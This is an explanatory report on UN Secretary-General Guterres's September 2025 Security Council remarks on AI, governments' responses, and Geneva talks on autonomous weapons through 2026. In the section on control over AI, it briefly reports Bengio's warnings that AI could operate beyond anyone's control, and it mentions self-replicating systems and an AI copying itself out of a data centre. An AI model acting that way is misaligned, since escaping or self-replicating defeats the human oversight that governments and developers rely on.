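# António Guterres's remarks on artificial intelligence to the UN Security Council, 24 September 2025

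## What Guterres asked the Security Council to do

On 24 September 2025, United Nations (UN) Secretary-General António Guterres spoke to the Security Council, the 15-member UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, about artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on war and peace. He asked governments to keep humans in control of every use of force, to conclude a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that kill without human control, and to back two new UN initiatives on AI.

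### The meeting

This was the Council's 10,005th meeting. South Korea held the presidency that month, and its president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the meeting. Guterres spoke first, followed by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who spoke by video, and Yejin Choi of Stanford University. The meeting continued on 25 and 26 September.

The meeting was an open debate, in which any UN member state outside the Council may ask to speak. The Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), a guide to its working methods, distinguishes this from a briefing, where invited speakers address the Council and its members may then respond.

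The Republic of Korea's *Concept note for the Security Council high-level open debate* (2025) proposed the Council's first open debate on AI, after two "open briefings" since 2023. Guterres had used the word "debate" more loosely in July 2023, when he thanked the United Kingdom for "convening the first debate" on AI in the Council, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). The United Kingdom's *Concept note for the Security Council briefing on the theme "Artificial intelligence"* (2023) called that meeting a briefing in its title, and "open" in "open briefings" means only that the public could watch. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts July 2023 as the Council's first formal meeting on AI, a December 2024 session under the American presidency as the second, and September 2025 as the third. The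 September 2025 meeting was the first of these to let states outside the Council speak.

A concept note is a short paper that the presidency circulates to steer discussion. South Korea's put four questions to states:

- How can they use AI to advance peace, and how should they guide its development to that end?
- How can the Council help ensure responsible use, for example in peace operations and early warning of conflict?
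- Which risks of misuse are most urgent, and which of the Council's tools could address them?
- How can the Council reinforce work on AI already under way in the UN and elsewhere?

In the note, South Korea argued that the Council has a limited part to play, where the misuse of AI overlaps with the Council's existing responsibilities, such as managing crises or preventing the spread of weapons. The stated aim was to exchange views, in statements of three minutes or less, and the note contained no proposed text for adoption.

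### Benefits, dangers and two new bodies

Guterres said AI can support peace by helping aid agencies anticipate food shortages and displacement, supporting mine clearance and identifying places where violence may break out. He then warned that recent wars had become testing grounds for AI-powered targeting and autonomy. He said AI-enabled cyberattacks can disable critical infrastructure within minutes, and fabricated audio and video can deepen domestic divisions and set off diplomatic crises. He also warned that large AI models' heavy use of energy and water, and their makers' intense competition for critical minerals, create new sources of tension between states.

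Before listing his numbered priorities, Guterres made several requests that did not need a Council vote. They concerned two initiatives that the General Assembly had established in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), to assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), an annual meeting on policy. According to the UN Security Council's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the session, he urged all member states to nominate eminent and diverse experts to the Scientific Panel, support its independence and regional balance, and supply the resources it would need for timely assessments. He also called on governments and other interested parties to participate fully in the Global Dialogue.

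### The four priorities

Guterres's first priority was human control over the use of force. The United Nations' press summary of the meeting, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*, quotes him as saying, "Humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm." He told the Council and member states to preserve human control and judgement in every use of force, on the principle that people, not software, must make and answer for these decisions. He also said that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, humans must make any decision to use them.

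Guterres's concrete request was a ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems that operate without human control. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, although states have not agreed on a definition. Mishra's UN News report, *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, quotes his deadline of "a legally binding instrument by next year", meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. The request was really for states as treaty negotiators. They discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a Group of Governmental Experts has the task of drafting.

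The scope of Guterres's appeal depends on what "without human control" means. An officer who looks at each target and approves each strike plainly has control. An officer who launches a drone with orders to hit any armoured vehicle it finds over a wide area during the next several hours has also made a decision, but has decided much less about each strike. Guterres did not say whether the second officer has control. Governments that disagree about this could all endorse his wording, which makes the appeal easier to support but less useful as a draft.

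His second priority was coherent global regulatory frameworks. He said AI systems must comply with international law from design to decommissioning and must never make it easier to acquire prohibited weapons. For military uses, he called for legal reviews, human accountability, safeguards against misuse and more openness between states. He also praised the Responsible AI in the Military Domain initiative, a series of intergovernmental summits that South Korea co-hosted in 2024.

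Guterres urged member states to take up his earlier recommendation for a dedicated and inclusive process on AI in the military domain, which covers intelligence, planning and decision support as well as weapons. He had made the recommendation in a report to the General Assembly, after the Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2024. In the speech, he did not propose a general treaty on civilian AI or any rule that would directly bind the companies that build the leading models.

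Guterres's third priority was information integrity in places of conflict and insecurity, meaning the reliability of what people there read, hear and see. He asked governments, online platforms, the media and civil society to build on an existing set of UN principles and cooperate in detecting and deterring AI-generated deception aimed at peace talks, humanitarian access and elections. He also asked for transparency throughout the life of an AI system, quick and verified tracing of where information comes from and how it spreads, and safeguards that stop AI systems from spreading disinformation. This was the only one of the four priorities to single out companies, namely online platforms. It also had the least defined process, since he named no forum to negotiate these measures and no date for them.

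The fourth priority was the AI capacity gap, the distance between countries that have the computing power, data and trained people to use AI and those that do not. Guterres argued that all nations should be able to shape the technology. He called for investment in skills and public infrastructure, more diverse data to reduce bias, and fair access to tools and computing power. He also asked states to support the options in a report he had issued the month before on voluntary financing for developing countries. No state would be required to contribute.

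### The case for acting, and its precedents

The strongest version of Guterres's argument starts from the fact that armed forces are already trying out AI in real wars, so the subject is no longer speculative. The harms cross borders and can arrive faster than diplomats can meet. If each state or region writes its own rules, dangerous uses can continue in the gaps between them. Delay also does harm, though he left this step mostly implicit, because it is far harder for armies to give up autonomous weapons they have bought and planned around than never to acquire them.

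Guterres cited past agreements as evidence that rival powers can agree on AI. He told the Council that, in areas from nuclear arms control to aviation safety, states had responded to destabilizing technologies "by agreeing to rules, building institutions, and insisting on human dignity".

The precedent of nuclear arms control shows that bitter rivals can limit weapons they consider vital, but it depends heavily on things that inspectors can count and measure, such as missiles, warheads, uranium and plutonium. As Guterres explained in July 2023, AI is different because powerful models are already available to the public, AI tools can move around the world leaving very little trace, and private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Autonomous weapons are also difficult to inspect, because the same drone may wait for a human's approval or proceed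 without it depending on its software, and an inspector cannot tell which by examining the airframe.

Nuclear arms control was also slower and less complete than the comparison implies. Twenty-three years passed between the first atomic bombs and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep their arsenals. Guterres asked for a ban on a class of weapons within about fifteen months, although states had some earlier work to build on, having established the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016.

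Aviation safety is a different kind of precedent. Governments and airlines all benefit from preventing crashes, so common standards serve nearly everyone, and a country can turn away aircraft that don't meet them. That is an encouraging model for civilian AI but a poor guide to weapons, because the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, excludes military aircraft. Guterres's most specific regulatory requests concerned military AI, where a state that restrains itself may give its rivals an advantage. The precedents therefore support his claim that agreement is possible, but they give much less reason to think that states could verify a ban on autonomous weapons or conclude one by the end of 2026.

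### What force the speech had

A Secretary-General can urge, report and warn, but cannot legislate. The office's strongest formal tool in this field is Article 99 of the UN Charter, which allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Council's attention any matter that may threaten international peace. Security Council Report's *Article 99 and Providing the Security Council with Early Warning* (2019) explains that the article lets a Secretary-General initiate a discussion there. Guterres did not invoke it in this speech and did not need to, since South Korea had already called the meeting. He spoke as a briefer and had no vote.

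Binding rules would have to come from a Council decision or a treaty. The Council can bind all UN members if nine of its members vote in favour and no permanent member uses its veto. A treaty binds the states that join it. The General Assembly can create bodies and start processes, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations to governments.

The Council itself could do little of what Guterres requested. Negotiators in Geneva were responsible for the weapons treaty, the General Assembly for the process on military AI, and individual governments for nominations to the Scientific Panel, while the fight against deepfakes depended partly on private platforms. The Council had the power to state a rule on human control over the use of force, and its permanent members, as major military powers, could have adopted one for themselves. But the Council mainly gave him an audience of heads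 of state and government who had come to New York for the General Assembly's annual high-level week.

The Council adopted nothing at the 24 September session or at either of its continuations. The outcome column is blank for all three in the UN Security Council's *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 2025* (2025). A July 2025 meeting under the same agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", had produced a unanimous resolution. But South Korea had planned the September session as an exchange of views, so the lack of an outcome is not evidence that a draft on AI had failed.

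### What had changed since 2023 and 2024

Guterres had made many of these points to the Council before. The table compares his 2025 requests and warnings with those in the official records for July 2023 and December 2024 (UN Security Council, *9821st meeting*, 2024).

| Subject | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | A treaty by 2026 against those that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law | A ban on lethal autonomous weapons; new prohibitions and restrictions by 2026 | A treaty by 2026 against those that operate without human control |
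| Nuclear weapons | Never withdraw human control | Avoid integrating AI with them "at all costs" | Humans must take any decision on use |
| Military AI in general | A multilateral process to develop norms, rules and principles | No military uses that violate international law | A dedicated and inclusive process, following his report to the General Assembly |
| UN institutions | Welcomed calls for a new UN entity | Recalled those calls; urged states to set up the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Nominate experts, provide resources and take part |
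| Information integrity | Warned of disinformation and deepfakes | Repeated the warning | Asked for transparency, tracing of sources and safeguards |
| Capacity | Warned of a skills gap in governments | Warned of a world of AI "haves and have-nots" | Asked states to support voluntary financing options |

The 2026 deadline for action on autonomous weapons is the most constant of Guterres's requests, but the weapons it covered changed. Read literally, the 2023 wording covered only weapons that both lacked human control or oversight and could not be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. The 2025 wording dropped the second condition, which on its face widens the ban. His broadest wording came in December 2024, when he said that no country should rely on AI "to select or engage targets autonomously", which might cover even a system with a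 human supervisor standing by. His 2024 appeal on nuclear weapons also went furthest. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons altogether is a much larger demand than reserving the final decision for humans, which leaves room for AI in early warning or planning.

The third and fourth priorities, on deception and inequality, covered problems he had raised in both earlier speeches, but in 2025 he asked for particular measures to address them. In 2023 he had also called for a global framework on the use of AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism, and had repeated warnings from AI's creators of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He did neither in September 2025. The dangers he listed that day came from people misusing AI or competing over its inputs. He did not discuss the possibility of humans losing control of advanced systems, which Bengio raised when he spoke next.

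Guterres retreated furthest on a UN agency for AI. In July 2023 he welcomed proposals for a new entity and named as models the International Atomic Energy Agency (which inspects nuclear facilities), the International Civil Aviation Organization (which sets standards for civil flight) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (which assesses research). The new body was to "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". By December 2024 he mentioned this only as something he had once welcomed, and in September 2025 he did not mention it. He gave the Council no reason, but the most likely one is that governments had by then settled on less. In September 2024 they had committed to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology.

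The Scientific Panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Guterres still cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as precedents in 2025, but nothing he asked for would inspect facilities or set technical standards, as the other two models do.

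## How governments and experts answered him

Nearly every government that spoke agreed with Guterres that AI can both help and endanger peace, and many repeated his call for human control over the use of force. They disagreed about who should write the rules. The United States refused to put any international body in charge of AI. Russia wanted the UN to coordinate without the Security Council's involvement, while China wanted the UN to have the central role.

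### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations summary. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralization, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He put his trust in free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations.

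Kratsios left out the middle steps of this argument, but they are easy to fill in. Any government that wanted to hold back its rivals or repress its own people would have reason to seek control of a body that could decide who may build advanced AI. The body's mistakes would also apply everywhere at once, so no country could show that a different approach worked better.

He acknowledged that improper use of AI can erode deterrence, destabilize relations between states and strengthen systems of political control. For national security uses, he pointed to the protections for privacy, civil liberties and transparency in American law. He also offered to export "full-stack" packages of hardware, models and software, with which allies and trading partners could build their own AI industries.

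Much of Kratsios's objection did not address what Guterres had asked for. Guterres had dropped his earlier interest in a UN agency for AI, and neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can control anything. Kratsios also said nothing about autonomous weapons or human control over force, where Guterres's requests would have constrained the United States most. The objection does apply to "coherent global regulatory frameworks", because a framework that closes the gaps between countries has to limit what each can choose for itself.

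The United States changed its tone during 2026 but not its position on this point. Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026), quoted President Donald Trump saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Both remarks are consistent with what Kratsios had said, since he objected to broad rules and to international bodies setting them, but not to all rules.

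The United States also does not object to the Council discussing technology when the subject suits US interests. In March 2026 it convened a Council briefing on energy and critical minerals, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). In its concept note, the United States argued that AI and robotics would make these minerals even more vital, and that a few dominant suppliers could use them for political coercion. Guterres had raised much the same concern about minerals six months earlier.

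### Russia's objection and China's embrace

Russia objected to discussing AI in the Security Council. Its representative could not see how AI as a general topic fitted the Council's mandate, and said Western states were overrepresented there and might use the Council to protect their technological lead. Russia wanted specialized bodies open to more states to handle the issue instead. It named a new UN mechanism on information security for cyberattacks involving AI, and the Group of Governmental Experts and the UN Disarmament Commission for military questions.

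The complaint about numbers has some basis. Six of the Council's fifteen members in 2025 belonged to NATO or the European Union, compared with roughly one in five UN members. But Russia has a veto, so those six could not impose a binding decision on it. They could shape the discussion when one of them held the presidency, because the president can choose themes, propose speakers and write the concept note.

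Russia also conceded that the specialized bodies had yet to agree on basic terminology, and concluded that Council discussion was premature. A government worried about how quickly armies are adopting AI could just as easily conclude that those bodies need outside pressure.

The Russian representative asked listeners not to read this as hostility to the UN as a whole. Russia backed a coordinating role for the organization and welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It saw the UN as a counterweight to summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and said the documents from those summits did not reflect everyone's views. Russia especially criticized the meetings on responsible military AI that Guterres had praised. Its representative argued that a small group of countries would end up deciding which uses counted as responsible.

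China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, took nearly the opposite view, calling the Council's role in global AI governance indispensable. China had been less supportive of Council involvement in some related subjects. At a November 2024 Council meeting on ransomware attacks against hospitals, China called the issue "highly specialized and technical" and suggested that other platforms would be more suitable, according to Security Council Report.

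Ma's position on weapons was close to Guterres's. He said AI must remain under human control and that states should prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, but he did not endorse a treaty by 2026. He spent more time on access to technology, and condemned "decoupling", the cutting of supply chains, and "high fences around a small yard". American officials had used a version of that last phrase to describe their limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Open access would help developing countries, as Ma argued, but China also had much to gain from the removal of those limits.

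### How far the supporters agreed

Portugal's president, Marcelo Rebelo de Sousa, strongly supported Guterres's call for an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. On the second day Ecuador asked for a binding framework on military AI, and the Holy See wanted an immediate moratorium on developing or using autonomous weapons while states negotiated.

France agreed with Guterres on the principle but not the timetable. Its representative said that no one should ever hand a life-or-death decision to a weapon operating without any human control. But France also said the Group of Governmental Experts must keep working beyond 2026, the year Guterres wanted a treaty finished. A government can hold both positions if it thinks a slower agreement would be better, though this gives up the urgency that was half of what Guterres had asked for.

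Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, wanted states to prohibit AI applications that lack meaningful human control. He cited Pakistan's recent conflict with India, in which he said one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions against another for the first time. These drones circle over an area before diving on a target. Asif thought AI made war easier to start and left leaders less time to calm a crisis.

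India's representative, Sibi George, answered the next day. He accused an unnamed neighbour of sponsoring terrorism under the cover of nuclear weapons, warned against stigmatizing technologies and said disarmament belonged in the appropriate forums, according to the Security Council's transcript of the resumed session. The exchange gives some idea of why general agreement on human control is hard to turn into commitments, as each country saw the danger mainly in what the other might do.

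Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said there was "only one way forward", which was resilience: learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society. He welcomed Guterres's report on military AI as a chance to build safeguards, but did not mention a treaty. A country can start building resilience without waiting for Russia or the United States, but resilience does less for civilians in a war zone, who depend on the restraint of the attacking army.

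Some governments responded with present wars in mind. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said peaceful countries must invest in defensive AI because "malign actors" were racing ahead. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said AI was helping his country defend itself, and repeated President Volodymyr Zelensky's call for global rules on AI in weapons. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said armies now needed to find and hit so many targets so quickly that "human fingers even today are often not on the triggers". If he was right, Guterres was asking some armed forces to give up a practice they already relied on, which is much harder than asking them not to start.

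### Dependence and who gets to build AI

Several African governments saw the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies as a security problem in itself. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said Africa had 18 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. He added that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technologies, especially military ones. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders hold the data and technology that communities depend on.

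Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Musa Kabba, said Africans had suffered after each critical invention, from the ships that carried them into slavery to gunpowder. He wanted a global framework for governing AI that would limit the power of a few states and private companies. He also wanted a worldwide survey of how armed forces and others use AI in conflict, because there was so little data.

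The United States proposed to sell these governments its technology, and China promised them 200 training and support programmes on AI and the digital economy. Either offer might be useful, but a country that builds its public services on another country's chips and models risks losing access if relations worsen. Somalia had this dependence in mind, and buying from a friendlier supplier doesn't remove it.

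Yejin Choi told the Council that developers had put most of their money into making models larger. The results were impressive, she said, but only a handful of companies could afford to produce them. She wanted governments to fund research into smaller systems that learn from far less data, adapt through interaction and identify gaps in their knowledge. She pointed out that children acquire common sense by observing the world, not by reading endless text. She also asked for shared public computing power and for models that work well in languages other than English, because she thought developers could not simply fix poor performance in those languages afterwards.

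Smaller models would probably do more for independence than imported ones. They would also be easier for an armed group to obtain and run, and Attaf had asked in the same debate for rules to keep advanced weapons away from such groups. Choi did not address that tension. It doesn't rule out her proposal, since a model good at translation or crop forecasting need not be dangerous. But wider access makes safeguards at a few large companies less effective.

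South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, sought a formula everyone could accept. He said reversing technological progress was unrealistic, so states should compete for their national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind. He warned that the gap between countries could become a "silicon curtain". The next day Belarus's foreign minister used the image to accuse the West of shutting everyone else out. Lee's formula works well enough for disease research or famine warnings, but it helps little with advanced chips or targeting software, where a competing state would refuse the cooperation that others want.

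### Control over force and control over AI

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts. He said that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, yet scientists did not know how to build AI that would always follow instructions or avoid harming people. He called this problem misalignment, meaning that a system's behaviour departs from what people intend or what the law allows. He warned that, at the extreme, AI could "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", and he thought governments should plan for this even if the probability was small.

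Bengio also addressed the weakness in Guterres's comparison with nuclear arms control. Countries may not trust each other, so any AI agreement has to let each side check that the other is complying. He said researchers were working on ways to do this in software and hardware, but governments needed to invest much more. He also supported international "red lines" that no developer may cross, which more than 200 experts and public figures had called for that week.

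Guterres had not mentioned loss of control over AI systems in his speech, and the human control over the use of force that he asked for would not prevent it. A government could require an officer to approve every strike and still have no plan for an AI system that copied itself out of a company's data centre.

He had good reasons to leave this out. The Council deals with threats to peace, Russia already thought the topic was too broad, and Kratsios dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. A request about weapons at least gave states something they knew how to negotiate. Bengio, who has more authority on the science than a Secretary-General, was also there to explain the wider danger.

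But not everyone thought the Council was the wrong forum. According to the UN Security Council's transcript, Guatemala's foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, suggested on the second day that the Council consider its own red lines. He listed AI that improves itself in repeated cycles, AI that replicates on its own and AI that helps to create weapons of mass destruction.

Guterres went further when he returned to the Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, and on common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also wanted a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", and accountability for the companies that build these systems. His silence on frontier AI in 2025 therefore looks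 like a choice about what to ask for that day, rather than a settled view that the Council had no role in it. Still, none of his four priorities that September dealt with the danger Bengio described.

### What the Council should do

Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, made the most modest request, asking that the Secretary-General regularly brief the Council on AI developments that affect peace and security, and that the Council consider the risks of AI in its work to protect civilians, aid workers and UN staff. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, wanted much more from the Council, which he thought could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce standards that limit the use of AI against humans.

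Russia's objection is strong against the Polish proposal, because most governments would have no say if the Council's fifteen members wrote general rules for every army in the world. It is much weaker against the Slovenian proposal, because a briefing binds nobody and the Council can hardly judge whether a development threatens peace without hearing about it.

Singapore suggested a role between the two, in which the Council could coordinate the response if an AI incident led one state to misread another's intentions. Morocco proposed that the Council consider a measure for AI similar to resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. Dangerous AI capabilities are much harder to define than missiles, however.

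Council members had resisted even modest steps before. In October 2024 the Council agreed a presidential statement, a formal text that needs the consent of all fifteen members, on scientific developments and peace. Earlier drafts had apparently encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in reports on particular conflicts, and had referred to expert advice. Members removed both, along with a reference to the need to anticipate such developments, according to Security Council Report. Slovenia's request was close to what the Council had declined eleven months earlier.

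The same publication describes how the UN divided its work on small arms and offers this as a possible model for cyber threats. General Assembly processes produced the general norms, and the Council applied them in arms embargoes and peacekeeping mandates. A similar division for AI would address much of Russia's complaint and still give the Council a role. It might also be slow. The Council first took up small arms as a separate subject in 1999 but did not adopt a general resolution on them until 2013.

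### The Council's return to AI

The Council has returned to AI several times since September 2025, mostly through informal steps and debates on other subjects. On 31 December 2025, as its term on the Council ended, Slovenia issued a joint statement with France, Denmark and Greece. As the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* explains, the four promised to keep following what AI means for the Council's mandate but took no position on how to govern AI. That avoided a fight over jurisdiction, but the statement came from only four members, not the Council.

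At a Security Council meeting on counter-terrorism on 11 September 2026, members discussed militants' use of AI and drones. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which republishes UN News coverage, reported that members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after tense talks on issues including its wording on new technology. Global Issues also reported that an October debate on shipping covered autonomous vessels and cyberattacks.

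Latvia did the most to keep AI on the Council's agenda. Its foreign minister, Baiba Braže, had promised in the September 2025 debate to bring AI back once Latvia joined. In November 2026 Latvia held the presidency for the first time and made new technologies one of its priorities, according to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026). Global Issues reported that a new informal group of experts, set up to follow technology for the Council, first met on 18 November. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March as a way to bring technology into the Council's existing work without first settling the argument over its mandate.

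Six days later the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change, where Guterres made his requests about frontier AI. On the question of mandate, he said that the Council has "a special duty" to ensure that competition over new technologies does not destabilize peace and security, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. This claim is narrower than Poland's and harder for Russia to dismiss. Russia's own representative had warned in 2025 that a race for AI without matching efforts on safety could, like the arms race, threaten humanity's future.

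## Whether rules on military AI should be binding

Almost every government that addressed the Council wanted people to keep control of weapons, but they disagreed much more about whether to make this a legal duty. States argued over that question in Geneva, and by the end of November 2026 they had neither a treaty on autonomous weapons nor an agreement to negotiate one.

### Where the 2026 deadline came from

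Guterres set the date in July 2023, in the policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*. The treaty was to include the ban he described to the Council that month and regulate all other autonomous weapons. He repeated the date that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

The CCW's members did not adopt his deadline. In November 2023 they gave their Group of Governmental Experts a smaller job. UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, quotes the group's mandate, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element might be a definition or a rule that a treaty could later contain. The group was to report in November 2026 to the CCW's Review Conference, which meets roughly every five years. Even if the group had agreed on a set of elements, states would have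 had about six weeks to negotiate a treaty before his deadline.

### How one state can block the CCW

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. States banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995, before any army had used them in war. They adopted the most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, in 2003.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government that dislikes one can stay out and doesn't need a veto to protect itself. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol on lasers, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents.

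But CCW members decide by consensus, even on whether to start negotiating, so one state can stop the other 127 from drafting rules that would never have applied to it. It may well want to, because a widely supported ban can make a weapon disreputable and discourage allies from helping to use it. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so one state can't block a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations.

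### What would count as human control

Many supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict. For the others, states could limit the kinds of target and the area and duration of an attack, and require that someone be able to call it off.

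A loitering munition built to destroy air-defence radars can circle over a stretch of the front for up to two hours and dive at the first signal that matches a radar in its memory. The officer who launches it chooses the type of target and the area, but nobody chooses the particular radar. Israel's Harpy has worked broadly like this since the 1990s.

This munition probably fits the experts' working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's running draft, described such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The final version excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, 日本時事新聞 reported.

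Whether the officer has enough control is a separate question. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and an officer who knows the area, the enemy's radars and the weapon's limits could exercise that judgement before launch. Many treaty supporters might accept this as enough control in this case, since a military radar in open country is hard to mistake for anything civilian.

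The same munition could also carry a camera and search for trucks over a city for six hours. A truck may be carrying ammunition or bread, and people may gather around it long after the officer has launched the munition. The American standard would still leave the decision to the commander's judgement and existing law. A treaty with firm limits on targets, area and time could prohibit the attack in advance.

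China would ban much less. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, it described the weapons of concern as those that combine several features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can evolve by learning. That ban would not cover a truck-hunting munition with an abort button. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so China can support a prohibition without giving up much.

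### Why many states want a treaty

Suppose the munition destroys a bakery van, although the commander had good reason to trust it and the programmers never saw the city. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, so a court may find nobody to convict. The attacking state remains responsible, but the victims will rarely have a practical way to make it pay compensation.

A treaty could make the legal duty apply earlier. If it limited how long a munition may search a populated area, an officer who exceeded the limit would be in breach whatever the munition hit. Some gaps in accountability would remain, but investigators could check whether the limit had been exceeded.

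Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and requires feasible precautions. But it does not specify how long, or over how large an area, a machine may search for targets on its own, so each army decides for itself, usually in secret. That is the main reason to think new rules would help civilians.

Supporters of binding rules also say that armies are adopting AI faster than diplomats are agreeing on how to regulate it. AI-assisted weapons have been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), though that category includes more than weapons that choose their own targets. Activists cited by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts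 but not yet on a wide scale. If they are right, states still have some time to act before armies come to depend on such drones.

A treaty need not take decades once states agree to negotiate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said 15 months can be enough, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The cluster munitions treaty took about that long, from February 2007 to May 2008, but its supporters negotiated outside the CCW and without the largest military powers.

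### Why others prefer guidelines or existing law

The war in Ukraine shows the military argument most clearly. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack alone still works. An army that gave up this ability would lose drones, and perhaps soldiers, to an enemy that had kept it.

In a paper of 4 November 2026, described by 日本時事新聞, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. The claim about civilians is plausible for a single strike, since a munition that recognizes a tank may do less damage than a barrage of shells, but it is less convincing for a whole war, because cheap and accurate weapons also let an army attack far more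 often.

Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance with a treaty on weapons whose autonomy depends on software, but compliance with voluntary guidelines would also be hard to verify. The protocol on blinding lasers is binding without having inspectors, though armies had much less to lose by giving up those lasers than they would by giving up autonomous weapons.

Opponents of a treaty can also object that definitions are unsettled. This objection became weaker in 2026, when the experts agreed on a working description, but states still disagree about how much human control is enough. A treaty that left this vague might add little to existing law.

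The best argument against a treaty now is that rival states might stay out. 日本時事新聞 argues that if North Korea, Russia and China did not join, Japan would accept limits that did not apply to its neighbours' weapons. The 1997 landmine ban partly supports both sides. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared Russia.

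This is a good reason to spend time trying to bring in the major powers. But those powers have not shown that they would accept serious limits in a voluntary text, which weakens the case for settling for guidelines.

### The approach to the Review Conference

Support for negotiations grew during the experts' last year of work. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 CCW parties, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

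The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. They agreed that weapons should operate under a responsible human chain of command, that commanders should limit the targets, duration and area of an attack, and that people cannot pass responsibility to a machine. The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit. It said a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

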